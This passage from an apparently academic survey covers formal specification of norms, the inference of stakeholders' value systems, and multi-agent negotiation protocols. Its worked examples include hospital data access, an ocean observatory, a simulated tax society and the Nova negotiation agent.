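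A norm with a real condition starts out as *conditional*. When its antecedent becomes true, the norm becomes *detached*, which means that it is now in force. If the antecedent can no longer become true, for instance because the agency has missed a deadline for presenting its case, the norm has *expired*. Unconditional norms start out detached and never expire. What happens to a detached norm depends on its type:

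| | Commitment | Prohibition | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consequent happens | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| The consequent never happens | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |
| Who is accountable for a violation | Subject, to the object | Subject, to the object | Object, to the subject |

Unlike a permission, an authorization makes the party that grants it accountable. A hospital's software can represent permissions as a list of who may open which files, but this list does not oblige anyone to keep them available.

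"Never" is difficult to apply without a deadline, because a physician who has not treated a patient can always claim that they will do so soon. Aydoğan and colleagues do not include explicit deadlines in their notation, but they allow events such as "the agency failed to present its case in time", which can stand in for a deadline.

The treatment of authorizations also has odd consequences. If an officer presents a case and then decides not to read the file, the hospital is in violation under the life cycle, because the access never happens. An officer who reads the file without presenting a case satisfies the authorization, because the consequent may come before the antecedent. So the hospital needs a separate prohibition on access without a case.

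Singh, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, defines authorizations in almost the opposite way. Reading the file without a case violates the authorization, but leaving it unread violates nothing. Two programs that use the word "authorization" could therefore identify different parties as at fault for the same events, so negotiators need to agree on the life cycle as well as the norms.

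### Comparing norms and finding clashes

A party considering a concession needs to know whether one norm is stricter than another. Aydoğan and colleagues compare only norms with the same type, subject and object. Norm *n* is *stronger* than norm *m* if *n* is detached (that is, it applies) whenever *m* is detached, and *m* is satisfied whenever *n* is satisfied.

By this definition, a commitment to treat patients is stronger than a commitment to treat them in emergencies. An authorization to read records at any time is stronger than one that requires a case. The stronger authorization gives the officer more freedom and places a heavier burden on the hospital.

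Many pairs of norms cannot be ranked by strength. For example, one norm may be an unconditional commitment to treat patients, while another is a commitment, only in emergencies, to treat patients and document the treatment. The first applies more often, but the second requires more when it applies, so neither is stronger. A stakeholder also cannot choose between norms by strength alone, because a norm can serve one value and damage another.

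The clashes between the three hospital norms are not visible in the notation, where nothing in `treat` contradicts `disclose_information`. Singh proposes checking that no party is prohibited from satisfying a commitment, but a program can apply this check here only if someone has specified that treating a patient in an emergency can require disclosure.

The clash between the prohibition and the authorization is more complicated because they bind different parties. Suppose an officer presents a case and can get the information only from the physician. The physician is accountable to the hospital if he discloses it, but if he doesn't, the hospital is accountable to the officer for withholding access.

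Under Singh's rules for changing norms, the party that benefits from a norm may release the other party from it, so the hospital could waive the prohibition. The patient could not object, because the norm does not mention her. A legal department worried about this could propose `p(physician, patient, not consent, disclose_information)`, which makes the physician accountable to the patient and gives the patient the right to waive the norm. The difference between the two prohibitions is easy to miss in a discussion about "privacy", but it may matter more to the patient than the exact wording of the exceptions.

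### Governing an ocean observatory

Singh developed his approach for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project for sharing data and instruments such as underwater gliders and salinity sensors. Its planners had to allow for thousands of stakeholders and tens of thousands of physical resources, most of which the project would not own. Scientists usually arranged access to resources "by phone call", which would not work on this scale. Nearly all the original technology would also become obsolete during the project, so Singh wanted a specification that did not depend on it.

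Singh's norms have a fifth element, the organisation in which the norm arises and to which the parties can complain. He also adds two types of norm. A *sanction* specifies the penalty for a violation, such as expulsion. A *power* is the ability to change other people's norms. A system administrator, for example, has the power to admit a member by creating an account, but may be prohibited from doing so without approval. If she creates one without approval, the account works until someone revokes it, and she may face a sanction.

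Software can block unauthorized actions within the observatory, but it can't stop a researcher from posting shared data on an outside website. Singh uses prohibitions for such actions and attaches a sanction to each. If a researcher from a laboratory in Monterey misuses an instrument that belongs to a colleague in Chesapeake Bay, the colleague complains to the Chesapeake laboratory. The complaint then passes through the organisation that links the two laboratories, and the Monterey laboratory must deal with its researcher or risk losing its membership.

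One of Singh's scenarios shows why it can be useful to leave violations possible. A researcher discovers a severe algae bloom beneath the surface of the bay and reports it to the press, although she has agreed not to publish on her own. The organisation excuses her because she acted to protect public health. Software that prevented every prohibited act would have kept the warning from the public.

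The parties can change their norms while the system is running. If one laboratory proposes a change to the partnership, the change takes effect only if the other agrees. Without that agreement, the first may leave under the existing terms. Each laboratory uses its own methods to decide whether to accept a change. Singh's system records and applies what the parties agree on, but does little to help them reach an agreement.

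Singh supports his approach by working through scenarios like these. This shows that the notation can describe them, but not that oceanographers could write such norms themselves or would resolve their disputes faster with them. Singh and colleagues describe this and the other applications in their collection as early-stage research.

### Checking rules for a body sensor network

More recent work focuses more on finding conflicts before a system goes into use. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* applies this to a body sensor network, which monitors a patient's vital signs to detect emergencies. The researchers begin with three kinds of goals: what the system should do, how it should adapt to changes, and which values it must respect. One value goal is to monitor only the vital signs the patient has authorized.

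They break the goals down into tasks, such as obtaining consent or tracking vital signs outdoors, and a program translates the tasks into rules in a language called SLEEC (short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that" and can include a deadline or an exception. The language is close enough to ordinary English that lawyers and physicians should be able to review the rules.

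SLEEC rules handle time better than the hospital norms do, but they do not specify a subject and an object. They are instructions to one system, so a patient cannot tell from a violation alone whom to hold accountable.

A second program then searches for conflicts, where triggering one rule leads to the violation of another, either always or only in certain situations. It found one conflict of the second kind. One rule required the system to be tracking vital signs outdoors within 300 seconds of starting that task, and another prohibited this tracking once the patient had switched to partial monitoring. If the patient changed her consent during outdoor tracking, the system could not follow both rules and would get stuck.

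The researchers gave this diagnosis and a diagram of the goals to the two requirements experts and the system's engineer. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function, so the group ruled out stopping the monitoring. They agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after a change of consent.

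This resolved the conflict by weakening the rule that protected the patient's choice. The system may now keep tracking a patient outdoors even if she agreed only to partial monitoring, although it no longer attaches her name to the data. That may be a sensible compromise if the sensors have to stay on, but the patient might have preferred to take them off or pay for different hardware.

The researchers call the evaluation preliminary, and it supports only modest conclusions. It covered one system, one negotiation and three technically trained people, and it reused scenarios from an earlier study of the same conflict-finding program. All three participants had the diagram and the diagnosis, and no other group attempted the task without these aids. The engineer already knew that the sensors had to stay on, so the group might have found the problem just by discussing what happens when a patient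 withdraws consent.

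## Describing values and measuring how well a norm serves them

The people who revised the body sensor network gave up some of the patient's control over her data to keep the sensors running. They did not estimate how much privacy she would lose or how much safety she would gain. Software that helps people compare such trade-offs needs numbers for both, as well as information about how much each person cares about privacy and safety.

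### A value system in numbers

A formal value system has four parts:

- A list of *values*, such as safety and privacy.
- A list of *alternatives*, which can be single norms, whole specifications or courses of action.
- A *matrix of judgements*, which is a table with a row for each alternative and a column for each value. Each entry gives one person's view of how well that alternative serves that value.
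- A *vector of weights*, with one number for each value. The weights usually add up to 1.

The simplest way to score an alternative is to multiply each judgement by the weight of its value and add up the results. With two values, the score is `w1 × a1 + w2 × a2`.

People who give values the same weights can still disagree about an alternative. Suppose a nurse and a patients' representative are comparing two rules for emergencies, and both give safety and privacy a weight of 0.5 each. The nurse takes privacy to mean that patients can find out who has read their records, while the representative takes it to mean that few people can read them. The scores, from 0 to 10, are invented.

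| Rule | Safety (both) | Privacy (nurse) | Privacy (representative) | Nurse's total | Representative's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any physician may open the record, and the hospital tells the patient who did | 8 | 7 | 3 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Only the patient's care team may open it, and the hospital tells the patient nothing | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 7 |

Bargaining over the weights would not help much here. The nurse thinks the first rule is better on both values, so she would prefer it under any weights. The representative would switch to it only if safety had more than two-thirds of the weight. They would do better to discuss what they mean by privacy, which might lead them to a third rule that gives only the care team access and also informs the patient.

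The example also shows how an observer can misread people. Someone who assumed that the nurse shared the representative's idea of privacy would infer from her choice that she puts more than two-thirds of her weight on safety, when in fact she puts half.

Experts disagree about the meaning of values too. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, points out that economists have many formulas for income inequality alone, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. A policy can reduce inequality by one of these measures and increase it by another.

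Even when people agree on what the values mean, the weights they give them are hard to interpret until they also agree on units. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability. A route through the city takes 1.8 units of time and 2.0 of fuel, and a motorway route takes 2.1 and 1.2. The weighted totals are 5.6 for the city and 5.4 for the motorway, so the driver chooses the motorway for its lower total, even though it is slower and he cares more about efficiency. If he measured time in units half as long, the time figures would double and the totals would be 9.2 for the city and 9.6 for the motorway, so the same weights would favour the city.

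### Finding out what people value

Enrico Liscio and colleagues call the process of working out these numbers *value inference* and divide it into three steps. The first is to identify the values that matter in the situation, for instance by talking to stakeholders or using software to classify what they write. A value that analysts overlook at this stage gets no column in the matrix, so the later steps cannot take it into account. The second step is to estimate each person's value system from their choices, writing or conversations. The third is to combine these into one value system for the group, which requires deciding how much each person's views should count.

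This scheme leaves the source of the judgements largely unspecified. Osman describes a project with the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona that tries to learn them from doctors. The researchers are compiling cases that record each patient's condition, what the staff did, and how the condition changed. Doctors mark whether each action promoted or damaged four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. An algorithm then searches for the formulas that best match the doctors' answers. The study is ongoing, according to Osman, and as it stands would capture only the doctors' idea of autonomy, which may differ from the patients'.

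#### Learning from behaviour

The method that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested on individual agents learns the judgements first and the weights second. To learn the judgements, the program needs experts to compare pairs of action sequences and state how much better one of them serves a given value. It represents each answer as a number between 0 and 1:

`y = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))`

Here `A` and `B` measure how well the two sequences serve the value. If they serve it equally well, `y` is 0.5. The better the first serves it compared with the second, the closer `y` gets to 1. The program adjusts a neural network until the network's estimates of `A` and `B` reproduce the experts' answers.

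The program learns the weights by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what someone wants from what they do. It starts with initial weights, calculates how a person with those weights would behave, and adjusts the weights to better match the observed behaviour.

The researchers tried this on two simulations. In the first, firefighters in a burning high-rise choose between actions such as evacuating people and preparing equipment. They give different weights to professionalism, which means following good practice, and "proximity", which means saving as many lives as possible whatever the risk. After training on 10,000 comparisons for each value, the program identified the right preference in over 98 per cent of new comparisons, and its estimates of the weights were off by at most about 0.002.

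In the second simulation, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program predicted at least 95 per cent of each driver's preferences between pairs of routes, but it got some of the weights badly wrong. For one driver, who gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads in the simulation also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time behaves much like one who wants to save fuel.

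This error matters more in a negotiation than in a prediction. A mediator who relied on the estimate might offer this driver lower emissions in return for a longer trip, and the driver would see no benefit in the offer. To tell the two values apart, the mediator would need to observe or ask about choices where the two conflict.

Both tests were also easier than a real case. All the simulated agents understood the values the same way and chose by weighted sums. The program estimated the weights from each agent's complete decision rule instead of a sample of its behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well the method would work on real data.

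#### Learning from stated preferences

A related method groups people with similar weights. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), each simulated agent compares pairs of action sequences, once overall and once for each value. The program learns one set of judgements for everybody and a set of weights for each group. It assigns each agent to the group whose weights best predict its answers, recalculates the weights and judgements, and repeats. It also computes how each group would act and queries agents further about that behaviour.

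In the first test, 15 firefighter agents had five different value systems. The program sorted them into four or five groups and predicted about 97 per cent of their preferences, compared with 92 per cent for an existing method. The second test used 28 driver agents who valued reaching their destination, pedestrian safety and a comfortable ride. The program predicted 91 per cent of their preferences and the existing method 89 per cent, a gap not much larger than the variation between runs. The program's comfort ratings matched the agents' in only 75 per cent of comparisons.

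The program reduced the drivers' 14 value systems to between four and six groups. This could make a large negotiation manageable, since a mediator would have only a handful of positions to reconcile. But an agent with unusual weights ends up in a group that only partly shares its preferences, and a high average accuracy can hide this.

The method also requires a lot of input from each participant. In the car test, each agent supplied 800 comparisons before the follow-up questions began, half of them to check the results. These agents were simulated, and few patients would complete so many comparisons.

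### Scoring norms by simulation

A norm is harder to judge than a route because its effects depend on what many people do under it. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) therefore simulates a society under a set of norms and examines the state it reaches.

Their method needs a formula for each value that scores any state of the society from −1, where the state strongly opposes the value, to 1, where it strongly promotes it. The *alignment* of a set of norms `N` with a value `v` is the average score of the final state over many simulated runs:

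`Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state under N)]`

The norms contain adjustable numbers, such as a tax rate or the size of a fine. A search algorithm tries different settings to find those with the highest alignment.

Montes and Sierra demonstrate this on a society of 200 agents, each of whom starts with a random wealth between 0 and 100. In every round, the agents are split into five equal groups by wealth, and each group is taxed at its own rate. The money goes into a common fund, which grows by 5 per cent and is then paid back to the agents, with each group receiving a fixed share. Ten of the agents always try to evade the tax. The norms also set the probability of catching an evader, which cannot exceed 50 per cent, and the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

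The society has two values. *Equality* means that wealth is evenly spread, and its score is `1 − 2G`, where `G` is the Gini index (0 if everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 if one agent has everything). *Fairness* means that agents do not profit from evasion, and its score is `2p − 1`, where `p` is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group.

For each goal, a genetic algorithm started with 100 random sets of norms and repeatedly combined the best ones. It scored each set by averaging the results of 500 runs of ten rounds each. The table lists tax rates and shares of the fund from the poorest group to the richest.

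| Goal of the search | Tax rates (%) | Shares of the fund (%) | Chance of catching an evader | Fine | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Highest product of the two scores | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
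| Highest minimum of the two scores | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms for equality lower the Gini index from about 0.33 to 0.025, but most evaders end up as the richest agents. The norms for fairness tax the upper groups, where undetected evaders accumulate, rather than relying on heavier fines. They give the largest share of the fund to the middle group, where most agents are honest, and almost nothing to the poorest group, so that evaders who fall into it stay there.

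The poorest group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest agents are in that group too. The fairness formula doesn't count them because it measures only where the evaders are. The search optimised the formula as written, so anyone who finds the result unfair is using a different definition of fairness. Simulation is useful here because negotiators who had only read the formula might have accepted it.

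The last two rows of the table are both compromises. The third row scores 0.14 higher on fairness than the fourth, but 0.03 lower on equality. The simulation can calculate this trade-off but cannot determine whether it is worth making.

The agents in this example never change their behaviour. Honest agents keep paying even when the tax takes 79 per cent of their wealth. Evaders keep evading whatever the fine, so fines can only make them poorer. Montes and Sierra do not offer the example as a guide to tax policy, and they expect the best norms to change once agents can decide whether to comply.

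Other researchers have applied simulation to questions closer to real policy. Osman reports on a study in which experts judged which policies discriminated against the poor. In the simulation, those policies led to greater inequality. Like the tax results, this finding depends on how realistically the simulated people behave.

### Giving credit to single norms

Parties negotiating a package of norms will want to know which norms matter. Testing each norm alone can be misleading because a fine, for example, has no effect unless someone catches violators.

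Montes and Sierra use the *Shapley value*, a solution from game theory for dividing the result of joint work among the members of a team. ("Value" here means a number, not a moral value.) To calculate it for each norm, they add the norms to the society one at a time, measure how much the alignment improves when that norm is added, and average this improvement over every possible order.

Suppose catching evaders and making them pay only what they owe improves fairness by 0.2. Fines alone don't improve it, and the two together improve it by 0.6. If catching comes first, it adds 0.2 and fines add 0.4. If fines come first, they add 0 and catching adds 0.6. Averaged over the two orders, catching adds 0.4 and fines add 0.2, which sum to the joint effect of 0.6.

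In the tax society, a missing norm means no taxes, an equal division of the fund, no chance of catching evaders, or no fines. If all four are missing, nothing changes from round to round, and the alignment with equality is 0.34. The best norms for equality raise it to 0.95, and the Shapley values divide the improvement of 0.61 among them:

| Norm | Credit for equality | Credit for fairness |
|---|---|---|
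| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fines | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The second column refers to the best norms for fairness, so the two columns describe different packages. Still, they suggest that a party concerned only with equality would lose little by letting the other side decide how to catch and fine evaders in exchange for choosing the tax rates.

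A norm with a Shapley value of zero is not always irrelevant. In the package that maximises the product of the two scores, the tax rates have a Shapley value of zero. But adding a norm to that package sometimes lowers the alignment, so the tax rates may raise it in some combinations and lower it in others. Before a party gives up a norm because of its Shapley value, it should rerun the simulation without that norm.

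### Choosing norms from a ranking of values

Marc Serramia and colleagues start with a set of prewritten norms and select the best subset. As Montes and Sierra (2021) note in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, this is almost the opposite of fixing the kinds of norm in advance and searching for the best numerical parameters.

Serramia and colleagues use scores rather than simulation. For each value, one score from −1 to 1 rates how good or bad it is to perform an action, and another rates skipping it. An obligation promotes a value if performing the action is good and skipping it is bad. A prohibition promotes the value if performing the action is bad and skipping it is good, and a permission does so if performing the action is good. The decision-maker ranks the values, and the program searches for the set of norms that best fits the ranking. It rejects any set in which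 two norms are incompatible or one makes another redundant.

In one example, agents find garbage in their way and can kick it aside or carry it to a bin. Kicking it aside scores −1 for civility and 1 for timeliness. Carrying away all the garbage in sight scores 1 for civility and −1 for timeliness. The society should oblige its members to clean up whatever they see if civility has strict priority, and let them kick the garbage aside if timeliness does.

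The scores come from people's moral judgement, as do the links between norms and values that stakeholders declare in Nova. This makes the method practical where nobody can build a credible simulation, as in most hospitals. The method can also express the view that reading a patient's file without permission is wrong even if it causes no harm. A simulation that measured privacy by the number of leaks would record no loss of privacy if an official secretly read every file and told nobody.

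Direct judgement misses side effects. People asked whether fines for evasion promote fairness would probably say yes without considering whether anyone will catch the evaders. They would be even less likely to foresee what the fairness norms did to honest poor agents. Negotiators could use both methods, first judging which norms are acceptable in themselves and then simulating the acceptable ones.

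### Values that people refuse to trade

A weighted sum assumes that a large enough gain on one value can make up for any loss on another. Many philosophers doubt that values are always comparable in this way. Suppose a patient cannot decide between a treatment that protects her memory and one that protects her ability to walk. If she considered them equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a shorter hospital stay, should make her prefer it, but often it does not. Philosophers such as Joseph Raz conclude that neither treatment is better and the two are not equally good.

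A single set of weights cannot represent this, because it always scores one option higher or both the same. One reply is that the patient is merely unsure of her weights. A program could then keep a range of weights for her and rank one treatment above another only if it scores higher under all of them. This accounts for her hesitation, but it leaves some pairs of options unranked, and for those the program has to ask her or recommend neither.

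A more serious problem for negotiators is that offering a trade may offend people. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, told participants about a hospital administrator who could pay for a transplant to save a boy's life or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants were outraged that he would even consider the question, and they thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose to save the boy. When he instead had to choose between two boys, they respected him more for taking his time.

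Psychologists call a value *sacred* if people refuse to trade it for money or other material goods. Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, tested what happens when somebody proposes such a trade. They surveyed about 600 Israeli settlers, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students about their reactions to hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required their side to give up something many of them considered sacred. For the settlers this was land in the West Bank and Gaza, and for the refugees it was the right to return to their former homes.

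One group of participants read only the basic deal, a second read a version that added a large material benefit for their side, and a third read one in which the opponents also gave up something they held sacred. A weighted sum predicts that the material benefit will reduce opposition, or at worst make no difference. The benefit did make the deal more acceptable to participants who did not consider the issue sacred. Among those who did, it increased anger and support for violence, while the opponents' sacrifice reduced both.

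The study shows that adding something to a rejected offer, which is the standard remedy, can make matters worse. A program that treats each refusal as a request for a better offer could therefore make agreement less likely. However, the participants were reacting to imaginary deals in the middle of a violent conflict, so patients or nurses might react differently to an offer about medical records.

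Designers can respond by giving some values *lexical priority*, comparing options on the most important value first and considering the next value only to break a tie. If efficiency came first, the driver in the earlier example would take the city route because it is faster, however much fuel it uses. Weights can give the same result when there are only a few options. The city route saves 0.3 units of time and uses 0.8 more units of fuel, so it scores higher when efficiency has more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. But exact ties are rare, so under lexical priority the lower-priority values hardly ever affect the choice. For example, a hospital that gave privacy lexical priority over safety would have to accept any number of deaths to prevent one trivial disclosure.

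*Hard constraints* are less extreme. The parties name outcomes they will not accept, the program removes every option that leads to them, and the remaining options are weighed as usual. For example, the legal department could rule out any disclosure of psychiatric notes to the agency and bargain over everything else. This avoids insulting people by offering them compensation for something they hold sacred. The method fails if the constraints leave no options, as they would if a settler refused to give up any land and a refugee refused to give up the right to return to it.

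Parties may also present an ordinary preference as a constraint to gain an advantage, or sincerely believe in a constraint they would relax on reflection. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people who called a value absolute often accepted a trade when the harm was small or unlikely enough. It may therefore help to ask people about specific cases before a program treats their refusal as final.

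The experiment by Ginges and colleagues suggests a third response, *symbolic concessions*, such as apologizing, acknowledging the other side's claim, or giving up something one holds sacred oneself. In the hospital case, the agency might publicly admit that its earlier searches of patients' files broke a promise of confidentiality.

Gestures such as apologies are difficult to fit into a formal value system. An apology leaves the final state of a simulated society unchanged, so it adds nothing to a score based only on final states. To include it, designers would have to treat the apology as part of the offer and let each party judge the offer by who gave up what, as well as by the result. Even then, an apology may lose its effect if the other side learns that a program suggested it because it required giving up little.

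## Bargaining over norms by exchanging offers

Each party in the hospital may know how it ranks the possible rules on patient information, but the parties still have to find a rule they will all accept. Computer scientists usually handle this by giving each party an agent and letting the agents exchange offers. A protocol fixes whose turn it is and what counts as an agreement. Each agent's strategy determines which offers it makes and which it accepts.

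### Taking turns

The standard protocol for two parties is *alternating offers*. One party makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or leaves. They take turns until one accepts, one leaves or time runs out.

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what two perfectly rational parties would do under this protocol if both preferred to agree sooner. Suppose they are dividing one unit of money, and each round of delay multiplies its worth to both of them by `d`, a number below 1. The proposer needs to offer the other party only what refusing and making the next offer would be worth to that party. If the proposer's share is `x`, the other's share is therefore `d × x`, and since the shares add to 1, `x = 1 / (1 + d)`. With `d = 0.9`, whoever proposes first gets about 0.53, and the other accepts at once.

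This calculation requires each party to know exactly what the other wants. The hospital and the agency don't know that, so their agents have to make offers and see how the other responds. An offer proposes terms for a list of issues, such as price and delivery date. Most such agents score each issue from 0 to 1 and take a weighted sum, using scores and weights that someone fixed in advance. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), which studies people negotiating with a program, still uses this scheme.

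*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the *stacked alternating offers protocol* as the most widely adopted protocol for negotiations among three or more parties. As Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues (2017) define it in *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, the parties take turns in a fixed order, and everyone sees every offer. On its turn, a party can accept the latest offer, replace it with one of its own, or walk away, which ends the negotiation for everybody. An offer becomes the agreement once all the other parties have accepted it one after another.

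Suppose the hospital administration proposes a rule and the legal department replaces it with another. If the agency and then the administration accept the legal department's rule, the negotiation ends. Nobody finds out what the agency thought of the administration's rule, because the legal department replaced it before the agency's turn.

In a variant that avoids this, every party makes an offer and then all of them vote on each one. Aydoğan and colleagues compared the two protocols by simulating 600 negotiations under each, with three agents, ten scenarios and a three-minute deadline. All the agents aimed for a score of `1 − √t`, where `t` is the share of the time that has passed. This is a generous strategy, since after 45 seconds an agent aims for only half the maximum score.

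The stacked protocol produced a higher total score in all ten scenarios. In one, the three agents' scores added up to 2.74 under the stacked protocol and 2.44 under the voting protocol. However, in three minutes the agents got through about 15,000 rounds under the stacked protocol and only 3,000 under the voting protocol. The researchers suspect that the time spent on voting explains the gap. Hospital staff might manage a dozen rounds in an afternoon, so for them a vote on every draft could be worth the time. The researchers also left open whether the party that makes the opening offer has an advantage.

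Both protocols require everyone's consent, so a single party can block any agreement. *MOPaC* (Murukannaiah and Jonker, 2022) proposes a protocol that lets a subset of the parties agree. In one of its examples, a group of friends looking for flatmates may form more than one household. Partial agreement works when the people who disagree can stay out of the deal. It is less suitable for a rule on who may read patients' records, because the rule affects the patients no matter who agreed to it.

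### Negotiating obligations and sanctions

These protocols work for any subject, such as the price of a used car. *Norm negotiation in online multi-player games* (Boella, Caire and van der Torre, 2008) presents one designed specifically for norms. The protocol builds on the model of norm creation that Boella and van der Torre proposed in *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*.

Their example comes from EverQuest, an online game in which nearly 200 players joined forces against a monster called the Sleeper. Sony, which ran the game, had meant the monster to be unkillable. The players had to agree on who would do what, and the protocol divides such a negotiation into four steps:

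1. The players announce their goals and what they are able to do. Suppose player A wants someone to show the monster a picture, B wants someone to scare it, and C wants someone to throw stones at it. None of them can do what they themselves want, but A can throw stones, B can show the picture and C can do the scaring.
2. They agree on a shared set of goals that includes something for each player.
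3. They agree on obligations that will achieve those goals, and on sanctions for players who don't do their part, such as expulsion from the group or a loss of reputation.
4. Each player publicly accepts the norm by naming the personal goal it achieves. For example, A accepts it because B will show the picture.

In the second and third steps, one player makes a proposal, and the others accept or reject it in turn. If anyone rejects it, the next player makes a different proposal. The sanctions matter in the last step, because a norm is stable only if each player would rather comply than break it when the others comply.

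To save time, a player can claim that everybody shares a goal, and the others count as agreeing unless they press a button labelled "Not me!". This is convenient with hundreds of players, but in a hospital, a nurse who was too busy to read the message would count as agreeing.

The protocol does not specify which obligations players should propose or when they should give in. In the example, more than one agreement is possible, and the protocol does not select among them. Boella and colleagues illustrate the protocol with this example but do not test it. Nova, the system that Aydoğan and colleagues published in 2021, provides a strategy for making and accepting offers but leaves out sanctions.

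### How a Nova agent judges a norm

Nova is for parties who know what is important to them but could not score every possible set of norms in advance. Its agents instead use an *ontology*, a structured vocabulary, to judge norms as they come up.

All parties share a public ontology. It lists the names of the roles, actions, conditions and values, and records which roles are special cases of others. For example, a government officer is a narrower role than the government agency, which is narrower than "everyone". Each party also has a private ontology that holds its own judgements about whether something *promotes* a value, *demotes* a value, or is *preferred* to something else with respect to a value. A party might judge that written consent is better than verbal consent for privacy because it stays on record, but that verbal consent is better for patient safety because it is easier to obtain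 in an emergency.

The agent uses these entries to judge whole norms. A commitment or an authorization promotes a value if its consequent promotes the value and is preferred to its antecedent with respect to that value. For example, a commitment by staff to log out after using a shared computer promotes privacy, because logging out promotes privacy and is better for privacy than using a shared computer. A prohibition promotes a value if the action it rules out demotes that value and the antecedent is preferred to the action.

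The comparison with the antecedent is awkward for unconditional norms, such as an authorization for everyone to read patient records at any time. Their antecedent is `true`, so someone has to decide whether reading records is better or worse for privacy than `true`. Aydoğan and colleagues sensibly treat this authorization as demoting privacy, but they do not explain how to make the comparison.

### Revising an offer step by step

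A Nova agent does not write its counteroffers from scratch. It takes the opponent's latest offer and changes one part of a norm at a time, in one of three ways:

- An *actor revision* replaces one of the parties to the norm. If an authorization demotes privacy, the hospital can narrow it from the agency to a single officer.
- A *proposition revision* changes the antecedent or the consequent. The hospital could add the condition that the agency has presented a case.
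- A *type revision* turns one type of norm into another, such as an authorization into a prohibition.

An agent can combine several revisions, so the parties may end up with a norm that neither had in mind at the start. This distinguishes Nova from methods that settle a conflict by choosing one of the existing norms.

The agent scores each revision by adding its principal's weight for each value the revision is better for and subtracting the weight for each value it is worse for. Suppose the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.6, national security 0.3 and patient safety 0.1, while the agency's weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Narrowing access from the whole agency to one officer helps privacy, harms national security and leaves patient safety unchanged, so the revision scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for the hospital and 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 for the agency.

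A revision with a positive score is an *improving step*. The agent connects these steps into a *norm-value graph*, leaving out any that would create a cycle. The graph starts from the opponent's first offer, and each step leads to an offer that is better for the agent. An offer's score is the sum of the scores of the steps that lead to it. If several paths lead to the same offer, the agent uses the highest total. The *depth* of an offer is the number of steps on the longest path to it.

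A small invented vocabulary shows what such a graph looks like. Suppose there are only two roles, the agency and a single officer, and two conditions, "always" and "in a security case". Leaving commitments aside, the parties can then choose among eight norms on access to patient information. If the agency opens by asking for unconditional access, every improving step scores 0.3 for the hospital, and its graph ranks the norms like this:

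| Depth | Norm | Hospital's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agency may always have access | 0 |
| 1 | The agency may have access in a security case, or one officer may always have access | 0.3 |
| 2 | One officer may have access in a security case | 0.6 |
| 3 | One officer may not have access in a security case | 0.9 |
| 4 | One officer may never have access, or the agency may not have access in a security case | 1.2 |
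| 5 | The agency may never have access | 1.5 |

A single type revision can turn the agency's demand into the complete ban, but this path scores only 0.3. The ban's score of 1.5 comes from a longer path that narrows the authorization, turns it into a narrow prohibition and then widens the prohibition.

The ranking at depth 3 is questionable. If the hospital allows whatever no norm forbids, a ban on one officer leaves the rest of the agency free to read the records. The ban would then protect patients less than the norm at depth 2 if the hospital took that norm to mean that nobody else had access. The agent compares only the wording of the norms, not what happens in the cases they leave out.

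### Conceding and accepting

A Nova agent starts with its highest demands and lowers them as the deadline approaches. To do this, it sets a target depth for each offer, starting at the maximum and reducing it over time.

The paper contains a discrepancy here. The printed formula for the target depth is the maximum depth multiplied by the current time and divided by the deadline. If "current time" means the time that has passed, the target starts at 0 and rises. An agent that followed this rule would aim for depth 0 at the very start, where it would find only the opponent's own first offer, and it would accept that offer immediately. Participants in the experiment typically needed eight or nine rounds with Nova, so the actual program presumably used the time remaining:

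`target depth = maximum depth × (1 − time passed / deadline)`

At the target depth, the agent picks the offer with the highest score. If several are tied, it chooses the one most similar to the opponent's latest offer. It measures similarity by comparing the subject, antecedent, consequent and type of the two norms, and it treats terms as less alike the further apart they are in the vocabulary. Breaking ties this way does not lower the agent's score, and the opponent may find the offer easier to accept.

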